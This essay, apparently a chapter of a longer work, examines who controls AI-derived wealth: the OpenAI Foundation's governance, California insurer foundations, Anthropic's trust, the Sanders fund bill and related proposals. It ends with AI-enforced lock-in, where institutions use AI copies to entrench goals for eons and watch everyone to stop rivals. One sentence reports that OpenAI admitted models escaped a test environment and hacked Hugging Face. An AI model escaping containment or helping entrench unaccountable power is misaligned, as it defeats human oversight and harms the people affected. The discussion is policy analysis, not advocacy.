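The OpenAI Foundation is the charity that controls OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. At the end of 2025 it held shares and share rights worth about $167 billion and had spent almost none of this wealth. It holds the wealth for the benefit of "all of humanity", but the public has no vote on how to use it. The Foundation's eleven directors decide, and nine of them also sit on the company's board.

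The OpenAI Foundation comes closer than any other charity to the plan in Christiano's 2019 essay, in which people gather AI wealth first and decide how to use it later. Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026.

### From capped profits to ordinary shares

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. Investors' profits were capped, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit give up control of the business and run charitable projects in health care, education and science.

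The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities in their states. They pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in October 2025 they agreed not to object to a revised version. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Such a company must pursue a stated public purpose as well as serve its shareholders.

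According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received a 26 per cent stake, then worth about $130 billion, in the company. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

In return, the Foundation gave up its claim to profits above the cap. Suppose investors' profits were capped at 100 units in total. If the company paid out 110 units, the Foundation would have received 10 under the old arrangement, and would receive 28.6 as a 26 per cent shareholder. If the company paid out 1,000 units, the Foundation would have received 900 under the old arrangement but would receive only 260 as a shareholder. The old arrangement is better for the Foundation once payouts exceed about 135 units.

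The exchange therefore gives the charity more money if OpenAI becomes an ordinary success, and less if AI creates the enormous wealth that the cap was meant to capture. The warrant would make up some of the difference. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, points out that OpenAI has not disclosed the size of the warrant or the details of the profit caps. Without this information, outsiders can't calculate whether the charity got a fair price.

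### The shares that carry control

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, called Class N, rather than through its 26 per cent stake. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, only the holder of these shares can appoint the company's directors, and the holder can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, issue more Class N shares or give other shareholders a vote on directors. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares.

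Bracy (2026) notes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire 26 per cent stake and still control the company's board. In principle, it could therefore spend all its wealth and keep that control.

Selling its stake would slightly weaken that power, because shareholders can remove company directors too. According to Not For Private Gain, this takes a two-thirds vote, and shareholders other than the Foundation can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months. If every ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26 per cent against a removal, about 90 per cent of the remaining shares must vote for it. If the Foundation had sold its stake, two thirds of all shares would be enough, though the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

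### What the attorneys general required

Several of the conditions concern safety. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can stop the company from releasing a model, even one that OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company. Not For Private Gain criticizes the lack of a similar rule for other decisions in which profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

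The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a reduction in the rights of the Class N shares. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the proposal. The notice period gives the attorney general time to go to court, but not the power to veto the proposal. OpenAI and the attorney general can end the agreement only if both consent in writing.

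California Attorney General Rob Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would ensure charitable assets serve their intended purpose. But none of the memorandum's 28 paragraphs requires the Foundation to spend a minimum amount, sell any of its shares or consult the public about their use. The attorneys general negotiated in detail over who controls the company but left the use of the wealth almost entirely to the Foundation's board.

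### How much it holds and how much it gives

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million. It ended the year with $140.2 billion of equity in the company and $26.8 billion of rights to further shares, according to a tax filing obtained by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). This made it the largest charity in the United States by assets. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year.

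Those grants were about 0.025 per cent of its year-end assets, but the Foundation had received the shares only two months earlier, so its later commitments are a better guide. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025), who chairs both boards, announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", or technical work on reducing AI's risks, but gave no timetable. In March 2026 he wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. By December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the filing.

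A billion dollars is 0.6 per cent of the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion, and at a billion a year the $25 billion commitment would take 25 years to meet. American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets each year, which for the Foundation would be over $8 billion. It also limits how much of a single business they can own. Neither rule applies to the Foundation, because it is not legally a private foundation.

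An institution meant to keep options open can reasonably spend slowly. A foundation with a small staff that rushed to give away $8 billion a year could easily waste the money or create hundreds of organisations that depend on its grants. But the Foundation has not said that it is waiting for anyone to decide what the wealth is for. It has no assembly, period of public deliberation or date for a decision. A commission of outsiders advised OpenAI in 2025, and the Foundation started a $50 million fund for community groups on the commission's recommendation, but the directors were free to ignore the advice.

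### What is already fixed

The mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, rules out very little. It covers Alzheimer's research and weather forecasts for small farmers, and would probably cover cash payments to everyone on Earth. In March 2026 Taylor listed jobs and the economy among the Foundation's areas of work, but its website now lists only life sciences, AI resilience and civil society as priority programmes. A later board could change course without asking a court for a new purpose, which the trustee of Farrer's fund had to do.

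The same breadth lets the directors count the company's growth as charitable work. Taylor wrote that the business and the Foundation both advance the mission, and that the company's success will make the Foundation's stake worth more. A director who believes this can refuse to sell shares or to fund a competitor without feeling disloyal to humanity. American universities had similar freedom when they spent investment gains on better facilities instead of admitting more students.

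The Foundation's assets are much less flexible than its mission because nearly all of them are in OpenAI. Norway's oil fund, by contrast, owns about 1.5 per cent of each of thousands of companies. If a safety decision delayed a model and cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the Foundation's equity would lose about $14 billion at year-end prices, more than half of the $25 billion it has committed. The directors who must ignore shareholders' profits when they judge a model's safety therefore also run a charity that depends on those profits for its funding.

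The warrant may make this worse, mainly by rewarding risk. Suppose a cautious strategy would certainly make the shares worth eight times as much, while a reckless one would have an even chance of making them worth sixteen times as much or nothing. Ordinary shares have the same expected value under both strategies, but the warrant pays nothing under the cautious one and has an even chance of paying under the reckless one. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant rewards speed, but this is a less serious problem because only the share price after 15 years counts, so a company that grew steadily would do as well as one that grew early.

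New directors drawn by lot would inherit the Foundation's concentrated assets and be constrained by them. They could diversify by gradually selling OpenAI shares, at whatever discount buyers demanded, and buying shares in other companies. That will become easier if OpenAI lists its shares on a stock exchange, which it may do in 2027. The overlap between the two boards, by contrast, affects whether anyone in charge would want to sell.

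### Two boards with mostly the same members

OpenAI describes the relationship between the boards in two ways. *Our structure* says that the directors serve on both "to avoid fragmented governance", while a recruitment notice, *Come build the OpenAI Foundation*, describes the Foundation as a separate corporation that "operates independently". OpenAI calls every director on its original list independent except Sam Altman, the chief executive. In a May 2025 letter to the California attorney general answering a critical petition, it wrote that it was meeting all its legal obligations (OpenAI, 2025).

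These statements make sense if "independent" means independent of the company's management. Most of the directors are not OpenAI employees, and a board of outsiders can dismiss a bad chief executive. But the Foundation may also need independence from the company itself. A director who doesn't work at OpenAI can still owe duties to its shareholders when serving on the company's board.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory", because no one had seen the nonprofit impose its values on the business. Not For Private Gain accepts that the legal powers are real, but argues that even conscientious directors would struggle to remember which role they were in. The attorneys general's remedy was annual training for directors who serve on both boards, provided by the company's own chief compliance officer and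 outside lawyers.

The critics' one-year review, *OpenAI Report Card*, adds that some directors have personal investments in companies that do business with OpenAI. According to the review, Altman and the director Adam D'Angelo hold shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the California agreement. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. Because of such ties, a director who voted against the interests of OpenAI's business could sometimes lose money, though the ties do not show that anyone made a decision for personal gain.

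In July 2026 OpenAI added two more shared directors, appointing the bank chiefs David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY to both boards, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). The Foundation's senior staff also have close ties to the company. The five hires that Taylor named in March include a former OpenAI vice-president, an early member and a co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba. Zaremba leads the AI resilience programme, which is supposed to pay for independent tests of AI models. Not For Private Gain had warned that this programme might avoid research that exposed faults in OpenAI's products.

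### Christiano's appointment

The attorneys general gave the Foundation a year to find a second director who would not sit on the company's board. It appointed Christiano on 9 September 2026, several weeks before the deadline. He joined Kolter on the safety committee and, according to the Foundation's announcement, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

The *OpenAI Report Card* calls Christiano's appointment to the OpenAI board the bare minimum and says it may be a public relations move, since OpenAI had recently admitted that its models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The timing fits that suspicion, but a company looking only for good publicity could have chosen a less critical director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce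 the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also said that joining was not an endorsement, and that people should judge OpenAI by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

Christiano's expertise is in safety, though, and his appointment does little to change who decides about the money. Two of the eleven directors can ask awkward questions and resign publicly, but the other nine can outvote them.

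OpenAI's board has tried once to act against the wishes of almost everyone with a stake in the company. In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors, who then had full legal control of the business, dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Employees and investors had enough practical power to bring him back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had also explained their decision badly, so a better-prepared board might do better. But the Foundation's present right to dismiss directors is weaker than the control the board had in 2023, and the people who might resist it have far more money at stake.

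### How California separated charities from insurers

California had faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies. Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, in 1993. It at first said it owed nothing to charity, but regulators and consumer groups disagreed. When it completed the conversion in 1996, more than $3 billion went to two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. The conversion of another insurer, Health Net, had created the California Wellness Foundation in 1992.

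The HealthCare Foundation received shares in the insurer WellPoint, sold them over several years and passed 80 per cent of the proceeds to the Endowment. At first its wealth depended on one company, as the OpenAI Foundation's does now, but everyone expected that dependence to end. After the sales, neither the HealthCare Foundation nor the Endowment depended on WellPoint's success.

The separation gave the foundations considerable freedom. In 2010 the California Endowment began a ten-year, $1 billion programme in 14 poor communities. The programme treated bad housing and harsh school discipline as causes of ill health, and an insurer's board would have had little reason to choose it. The foundations had to work on health, a narrower purpose than the OpenAI Foundation's, but their directors could pursue it without considering the effect on a share price.

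They paid for this freedom by giving up control of the insurer. Also in 2010, Anthem Blue Cross, the successor to the converted business, announced premium increases of up to 39 per cent for some Californians who bought their own insurance. The foundations could fund research and campaigns about the cost of insurance, but had no seat from which to stop the increase. (The company withdrew it after reviewers found errors in its calculations.)

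OpenAI's critics have reason to want a charity that is free to spend its money and can also stop a dangerous model. Under the California approach, the OpenAI Foundation would have sold its shares and lost the power to halt a release. Class N shares separate that power from the wealth, so the Foundation could sell its ordinary shares on a fixed schedule, as the HealthCare Foundation did, and keep its safety committee.

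### Anthropic's trust holds power without wealth

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has already separated the two. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly in 2023, holds a special class of shares that lets the trustees elect some of the directors. At first they could elect one of five, and that number rose to a majority as time passed and the company raised more money. In 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and its appointees became a majority of the board.

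The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. If their directors delayed a model and Anthropic lost a tenth of its value, neither the trustees nor any charitable programme they ran would lose money. Christiano was one of the first trustees, so he has now served in both systems.

Shareholders can override Anthropic's trust more easily than the OpenAI Foundation. Under the rules Anthropic published in 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, although the required majority rises as the trust gains power. OpenAI's shareholders have no equivalent way to abolish the Class N shares. The OpenAI Foundation therefore has the stronger legal position, but Anthropic's trustees have fewer reasons to favour the company.

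| | Who holds the wealth | Who chooses the company's directors | Ties to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI Foundation** | The Foundation, mostly as OpenAI shares | The Foundation | Nine of 11 directors sit on both boards |
| **California insurer foundations** | The foundations, after selling the insurer's shares | The insurer's shareholders | None once they had sold the shares |
| **Anthropic's trust** | Founders, employees and investors | The trust chooses a majority | Trustees have no financial stake |

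Anthropic's trust has no wealth to spend, so it cannot decide what AI wealth is for. The company's founders, employees and investors own the shares. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, but the trustees have no say in where it goes. If Anthropic creates a great fortune, many private owners will each decide how to use their part of it. This avoids relying on a single board that could be captured, but it gives the public even less of a role than the OpenAI Foundation does.

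### Who could turn the wealth against the company's interest?

Suppose people came to believe that the best use of the Foundation's wealth was a $50 billion laboratory whose free AI models would compete with ChatGPT. The mission would allow it, since free models might well benefit humanity.

The Foundation's board would first have to vote on the plan. If all eleven directors took part, six would have to support it. Even if Christiano and Kolter both voted in favor, at least four directors who also sit on OpenAI's board would have to agree to pay for its competitor. Their duty as Foundation directors is to the mission alone, and they could leave the company's board if they found the conflict unmanageable. They could also sincerely decide that OpenAI's own products served humanity better.

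The Foundation would then have to sell about 36 per cent of its year-end equity. The California memorandum requires notice before the Foundation gives up control of the company, but does not mention an ordinary sale of shares. While OpenAI remains unlisted, the Foundation would need private buyers for $50 billion of stock, and they would want to know why the controlling shareholder was selling. A listing would provide more buyers, but news of the planned sale would probably lower the price of the Foundation's remaining shares.

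Nobody at the company could formally stop the Foundation after that. OpenAI's shareholders have no vote on the Foundation's board, and the company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and technology it reasonably needs for its mission. Employees could threaten to leave, as they did in 2023, but the threat might be less effective this time because the directors would be spending the charity's money rather than firing the employees' boss.

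If the board refused to consider the plan, outsiders would have few options. The Foundation's directors choose their own successors, like the hypothetical board of nine that kept appointing people who agreed with it, and the public can't vote them out. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general legally represents the Foundation's beneficiaries, "all of humanity", though only Delaware's voters elect her. She or Bonta could sue, and Bracy reports that Bonta's office has confirmed it is still investigating OpenAI. But either attorney general would have to show that the directors had breached their duties. A judge would not order the Foundation to build a rival laboratory merely because it was a better idea, just as the English judge in the National Fund case refused to decide the best use of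 £600 million.

The Foundation's directors can thus redirect its wealth easily, but redirecting it against their wishes would be very hard. Its broad mission and its Class N shares give them more legal freedom than most of the older institutions gave their trustees. The weakness is the board's membership, which could be corrected without selling any shares. If six of the eleven directors served only on the Foundation's board, a majority could vote on the shares without also answering to the company's investors.

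The present board would still choose those six unless the attorneys general negotiated a different method. They had the most leverage in October 2025, when OpenAI needed their agreement to restructure, and they used it to ask for two.

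## Proposed public funds holding AI company shares

A government, rather than a charity, could hold AI wealth. In June 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced a bill that would give a federal fund half of each of the largest AI companies in the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Trump administration have suggested smaller or vaguer ideas. None of these proposals is law, but the Sanders bill is detailed enough to show what a public fund might settle before citizens have discussed what the wealth is for.

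The bill has little chance of passing soon. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and no action since 18 June, when the Senate referred the bill to its Finance Committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. But the idea is popular. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) reports a June survey in which about seven in ten Americans said AI companies should have to transfer half their stock to such a fund.

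### A tax paid in shares

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* covers companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, computing hardware, advanced robotics or large AI models. Each would have to issue enough new shares for the Treasury to own half of the total. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, so an investor's 10 per cent stake would fall to 5 per cent. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI business within 90 days. At current valuations the fund would be worth about $7 trillion, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

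Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but a company would owe the fund more shares whenever it issued new ones. Suppose a company is worth 200 units and the fund owns half. The company then raises 20 units by selling new shares to investors, which makes it worth 220. The fund now owns 110 units and the new investors own 20, which leaves 90 for the earlier private owners, who had 100. Those owners lose half of the amount raised, so they would have a strong reason to prefer that the company borrow instead.

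The bill would also cut the OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company from 26 per cent to 13 per cent. The tax applies to every class of share, so the fund would apparently receive half of the Class N shares that appoint OpenAI's directors, and the bill has no rule for breaking a tie. Another clause, written to break up conglomerates, would stop AI companies from sharing directors with organisations that are not AI companies. Read literally, it would force the nine people who sit on both OpenAI boards to leave one of them, which would separate the boards more than the attorneys general did.

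The tax clause also means that the fund owns only shares in AI companies. Norway's oil fund diversifies, but nothing in the bill instructs this fund's managers to do so.

### Payments without selling

Each year Congress could spend 5 per cent of the fund's average value over that year, minus running costs. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people. Alaskans have recently received dividends of about the same size.

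The bill bars any payment that would require the fund to sell shares. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, the senator expects the cash to come from the companies' dividends. But a company pays dividends to all its shareholders, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total to give the fund $350 billion. The blogger Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, points out that a 5 per cent dividend is about ten times what technology companies usually pay. At the usual rate, each person would get about $100.

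Some of the companies may have nothing to pay out. Munis (2026), in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*, noted in June that OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable. Sanders replied that Americans could not lose money on shares they had received for nothing. That becomes less true once households and public services rely on the income. The bill averages the fund's value over one year, whereas Alaska averages over several, so a fall in share prices would quickly reduce payments to households. If the fund fell to $3.5 trillion halfway through a year and stayed there, the 5 per cent would come to about $770 a person that year and $515 the next.

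The bill would let Congress spend this income on direct payments or on a "decent and dignified standard of living", which includes health care, education, housing and a healthy environment. It sets no split between cheques and services, and Alaska's legislators have argued over a similar gap since 2018.

The principal would be harder to use. If, after thirty years, citizens wanted to spend $2 trillion of the original $7 trillion on a single project, the fund would have to sell shares, and everyone's yearly payment would fall by about $290. Congress would also have to pass a new law, though an ordinary one would be enough, whereas Alaskans would have to amend their constitution to spend their state fund's principal.

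Congress has redirected a fund like this before. According to the Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning research centre, the 1935 Social Security Act was supposed to build up a large reserve. Senator Arthur Vandenberg and many business groups feared that the government would invest it in private companies and gain power over them. Congress limited the reserve to government bonds, and within four years it had largely given up on building the reserve.

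The bill also forbids using the fund to rescue failing AI companies. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would have an incentive to keep them from failing. The ban only partly answers this objection, because Congress could still pay for a rescue from ordinary taxes. Congress would find it harder to refuse a rescue as people came to rely more on the payments.

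### Seven commissioners

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint the seven commissioners with the Senate's consent. Apart from the chair and vice-chair, the seats would be for people with backgrounds in labour, fund management, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security.

Sanders's office writes that the president would choose commissioners from "a list of bipartisan names provided by Congress". Under the bill itself, the Senate majority leader would draw up the lists for four seats, including the chair, and the Speaker of the House would do so for the other three. For five of the seats, they would have to consult senior committee members from both parties but could ignore their advice. A party that controlled both chambers would therefore write every list. No more than four commissioners could belong to one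 party, but the leaders could list sympathetic independents for the other seats.

Commissioners would serve five-year terms that the bill doesn't stagger, so the first seven would all leave at about the same time. This would prevent the slow entrenchment of the hypothetical board of nine, whose members chose their own successors. But it would let whichever party was in power then replace the whole commission at once. Replacing one or two members each year would make a sudden takeover harder.

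The protections against the companies are stronger. Commissioners could not own shares in AI companies, could not have worked for one in the two years before their appointment, and could not join one for five years after leaving. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. They would have to publish their votes every quarter.

The commission must promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but the bill does not rank these goals. If a company wanted to sell a system that would replace a million clerks, the commissioners could lawfully oppose it to protect workers or support it to maintain solvency. The goals therefore give the commission a great deal of discretion over how the companies behave, but they do not determine how the wealth is ultimately used. Congress would decide that in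 each budget, and the bill does not require the commission or Congress to consult the public first.

### Slowing the companies that pay the dividend

Sanders wants the fund to bring in money and to give Americans "the ability to slow" AI development. With exactly half the votes, the fund could defeat any shareholder resolution that needs a majority, but it would need other shareholders' support to pass its own. Its representatives on company boards could put the five goals ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

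If the commission delayed several new models and the fund lost a tenth of its value, the yearly payment would fall by about $100 a person. The commissioners would lose nothing, which would make them freer to act than the OpenAI Foundation's directors, whose charity would become poorer. But voters would lose money, and they elect the politicians who choose the next commission. They might think the added safety was worth $100, but they would all notice the smaller payment without seeing the accident that the delay had prevented.

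In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Sanders (Nathan, not the senator) and Schneier (2026) argue from the left that ownership would make the government want what the companies want, giving it reasons to relax regulation, suppress competition and encourage careless uses of AI. They point out that Norway's oil fund has not made oil companies greener, but this is a weak example because the fund's stakes are too small to steer a company. Stronger evidence for their argument is that Norway suspended the fund's ethical exclusions when they threatened its holdings in the largest technology companies.

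They would rather tax AI and separately build a public AI model, as Switzerland has done with Apertus, to give private companies a competitor. A tax would not remove the conflict entirely. A government that raised $350 billion a year from AI would lose revenue when AI slowed, whether it collected tax or dividends. But a government that relied on the tax could raise the rate to make up the difference, and it wouldn't have representatives in the boardroom asking for favourable rules.

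Cameron thinks income and control are incompatible. To raise much cash, the government must sell shares and lose the votes attached to them. Large dividends would avoid this, but they would take money the companies want to spend on growth. Under the bill, control takes priority when the two conflict, since the shares are protected and the income can vary. The promise of $1,000 a person is therefore the part most likely to fail.

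The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, objects in *An End to AI Competition?* that one owner would have representatives with identical goals on the boards of rival companies. The bill forbids the commission from voting its shares in ways that coordinate competitors, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce the ban.

A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, as Anthropic (2026) argues about measures to protect jobs. The commission could prevent this by using its votes to slow all the companies together, but the bill bans any use of its votes that "has the effect of coordinating" how they compete. The ban is a concern for people who want to slow AI down because, if it works, an industry-wide slowdown would probably need a separate law, which Congress could pass without owning any shares.

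*How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) defends public ownership as a way for people to influence how a few companies remake work and public debate. It also criticises the Trump administration for taking company stakes with little public discussion. The administration's 10 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel is now worth five times what the government paid, so a stake can be a very good investment without giving the public any say.

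The Hoover Institution warns that taking equity could also discourage innovation, because the value of AI, unlike that of oil, depends on private firms continuing to improve it. Taking half the equity in today's companies would not undo the models they have already built, but the tax would also apply to future companies. The owners of a start-up approaching $200 million in receipts would lose half their equity if it crossed that threshold, so they might sell the company or hold back its growth.

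Hoover's main concern, though, is how a government can manage so much wealth without political interference. Its best example is Canada's public pension fund, which holds more than C$700 billion and has independent managers. The directors are chosen mostly for expertise, and changing the fund's governing law requires broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces. This arrangement works well for a fund meant only to earn a return. It would suit the Sanders fund less well, because experts who are hard to overrule would be making political decisions, such as whether to block a profitable product.

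### Smaller and vaguer proposals

Sanders's bill names OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as industry leaders who support an AI sovereign wealth fund, but this exaggerates their support. Musk called for government cheques, which don't require a fund, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been more tentative than the bill suggests.

OpenAI has proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund could invest in companies that use AI as well as those that make it, according to a passage quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. This would make it more diversified than Sanders's fund. It could pay the returns directly to citizens. Policymakers and AI companies would decide together where the initial money comes from, which would give the companies a role in designing the fund. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence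 Age* (2026) calls these ideas "early and exploratory".

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sanders that he supported public equity but not a 50 per cent stake. Yet Gardels describes an earlier proposal by Altman for a yearly tax of 2.5 per cent of large companies' market value, payable in shares. Private owners would keep 97.5 per cent of their proportion each year, so a fund that never sold its shares would own about 22 per cent of each company after ten years and half after about 27. This plan differs from the Sanders bill mainly in being slower, which would give citizens time to see how the fund behaved before it became so powerful.

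In July, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* that the company had discussed transferring a much smaller stake of 5 per cent. At the $850 billion valuation in Stan (2026), *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, that stake is worth $42.5 billion, or a single payment of $125 per American. The Fulcrum describes a larger plan of Altman's, an $800 billion fund that the Treasury would sell off over ten years. Such a fund would have less time to create a constituency, but it would leave the public nothing to decide about later. It is unclear whether either plan is still under consideration, since Cameron cites a later report that Altman had privately rejected the 5 per cent plan.

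Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) listed national AI funds among ideas for further study, which it said were not necessarily the company's positions. In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic still listed such funds only as a possible policy for a future with record unemployment, and was "not yet ready to advocate" any policy for that case. It does currently support an investment account for every American, which could hold shares in AI companies. People could withdraw money for purposes such as retraining or moving house. Millions of separate owners would be much harder to capture than one board, but they could not easily combine their money for a shared purpose later.

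The Trump administration has given the least detail about how its idea would work. President Trump ordered plans for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but Schena reports little progress since. The government has instead made 30 deals for stakes in companies, worth $27 billion, without specifying how it will use the income. In June 2026, Trump spoke of making the public "a partner" in AI. His commerce secretary reportedly favoured a sovereign wealth fund, while his treasury secretary wanted to put AI shares into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children. When asked in October about taking a stake, the president said he might.

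In an earlier proposal, from 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute suggested that AI companies commit profits rather than shares. Companies would sign a Windfall Clause, a binding promise to give away part of their profits if these ever became extraordinarily large compared with the world economy. Suppose world output is $100 trillion and the clause takes 20 per cent of any profit above 1 per cent of that. A company that made $900 billion would owe nothing, and one that made $1.5 trillion would owe $100 billion. Signing would cost companies little while such profits seemed unlikely, so it was best to ask them early. OpenAI's former cap on investors' profits relied on similar reasoning, and the company replaced it once large profits had become easier to imagine.

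| | Who would hold the wealth | Who would decide its use | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sanders bill** | A federal fund run by seven commissioners | Congress, every year | The split between payments and services |
| **OpenAI's wealth fund** | A public fund | Not specified | Where the money comes from and who manages it |
| **Anthropic's accounts** | Individual Americans | Account holders, within withdrawal rules | How much AI stock the accounts would hold |
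| **Trump administration** | A federal fund or children's accounts | Not specified | Almost everything, including the size of the stake |
| **Windfall Clause** | The companies, until profits pass the threshold | A body to be designed later | Which people and causes benefit |

OpenAI and the administration have not specified the rules for their proposed funds. Whoever eventually writes those rules will have to decide the same questions that Sanders has already answered publicly, possibly in a negotiation with the companies and with much less time.

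### People outside the United States

Of these proposals, only the Windfall Clause was meant for the whole world. The Sanders bill states that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and that its wealth must benefit humanity, but the payments would go to people in the United States, about 4 per cent of the world's population. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, notes that people in other countries also created the material that AI systems depend on. If $350 billion were shared equally among the world's 8.2 billion people, each would receive about $43.

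Some people abroad would lose money under the bill. It would halve the stake that Norway's oil fund holds in each taxed company and give the fund nothing in return. It would also take about $70 billion of the equity the OpenAI Foundation held at the end of 2025, moving that wealth from a charity meant to benefit all of humanity to a fund for Americans. Most of the world's people would lose even their nominal claim to it.

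Schena lists Canada, Britain, South Korea and Saudi Arabia among the other governments that have begun planning AI-focused funds. But most countries have no leading AI company to tax, so they would have to buy shares at the market price, and the poorest could afford very few.

Congress could reserve part of the income for people abroad from the start. A tenth of the payout would be $35 billion a year, or about $100 per American. The same decision would be much harder after thirty years, because American households would be used to receiving the whole amount and the people abroad asking for a share would still be unable to vote.

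## Institutions enforced by AI

All the holding bodies described so far depend on people who can refuse to run them. This is largely why Christiano judged institutions with agendas of their own to be weak. A company depends on employees and shareholders whose goals differ from its own, and bureaucracies defend themselves poorly. The OpenAI employees' threat to leave in 2023 would have mattered much less if AI systems had been doing most of their work.

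If AI did a company's staff work, shareholders would still own the company and directors could still give its AI systems new instructions. But nobody inside would leak a document, resign in protest or quietly ignore an order, unless the designers had built AI systems that would. In the comments on Christiano's essay, the researcher Lukas Finnveden noted another problem, which is that institutions are easier to build for goals that are easy to check. Anyone can check a fund's value every day, but checking whether citizens have thought well about how to use the fund is much harder. AI staff might therefore make an institution far better at growing its wealth but only slightly better at preparing people to decide how to use it.

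### How AI could preserve a constitution

*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that with artificial general intelligence (AGI), people could build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. AGI is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can do.

The founders would first have to preserve their goals. A written constitution has gaps, which later readers fill as they like. Founders could instead store an entire AI system trained to understand what they meant, and it would give mostly clear judgments about situations they had not foreseen. They could keep copies in many places so that some would survive any local disaster, and digital error correction would keep each copy identical to the original.

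The institution would then need staff to carry out those goals. Human staff also want status, money and survival, whereas AI systems could do all the work without such desires. Designers could also test the AI systems in many simulated emergencies. The systems would still have to learn about a changing world, and learning might shift their values. The institution could therefore have a fresh copy of the original system rule on each hard question, after telling it only what it needed to know. It could also brief several copies differently and take a majority vote.

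Suppose each of nine copies of an AI has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a case, and their errors are independent. Five or more will be wrong in fewer than one case in a thousand. But if all nine share a flaw in their reasoning, they will make the same mistake, and adding more copies won't help.

Finally, the institution would have to survive its enemies. The claim that it could last millions of years depends on a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. It could then watch everyone else closely enough to stop them building a rival, and little except an alien civilisation or the exhaustion of usable resources would end it.

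Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as a sharp fall in the number of long-run outcomes that remain likely, much as in the urn example. This therefore also includes societies whose rulers could change them but almost certainly won't.

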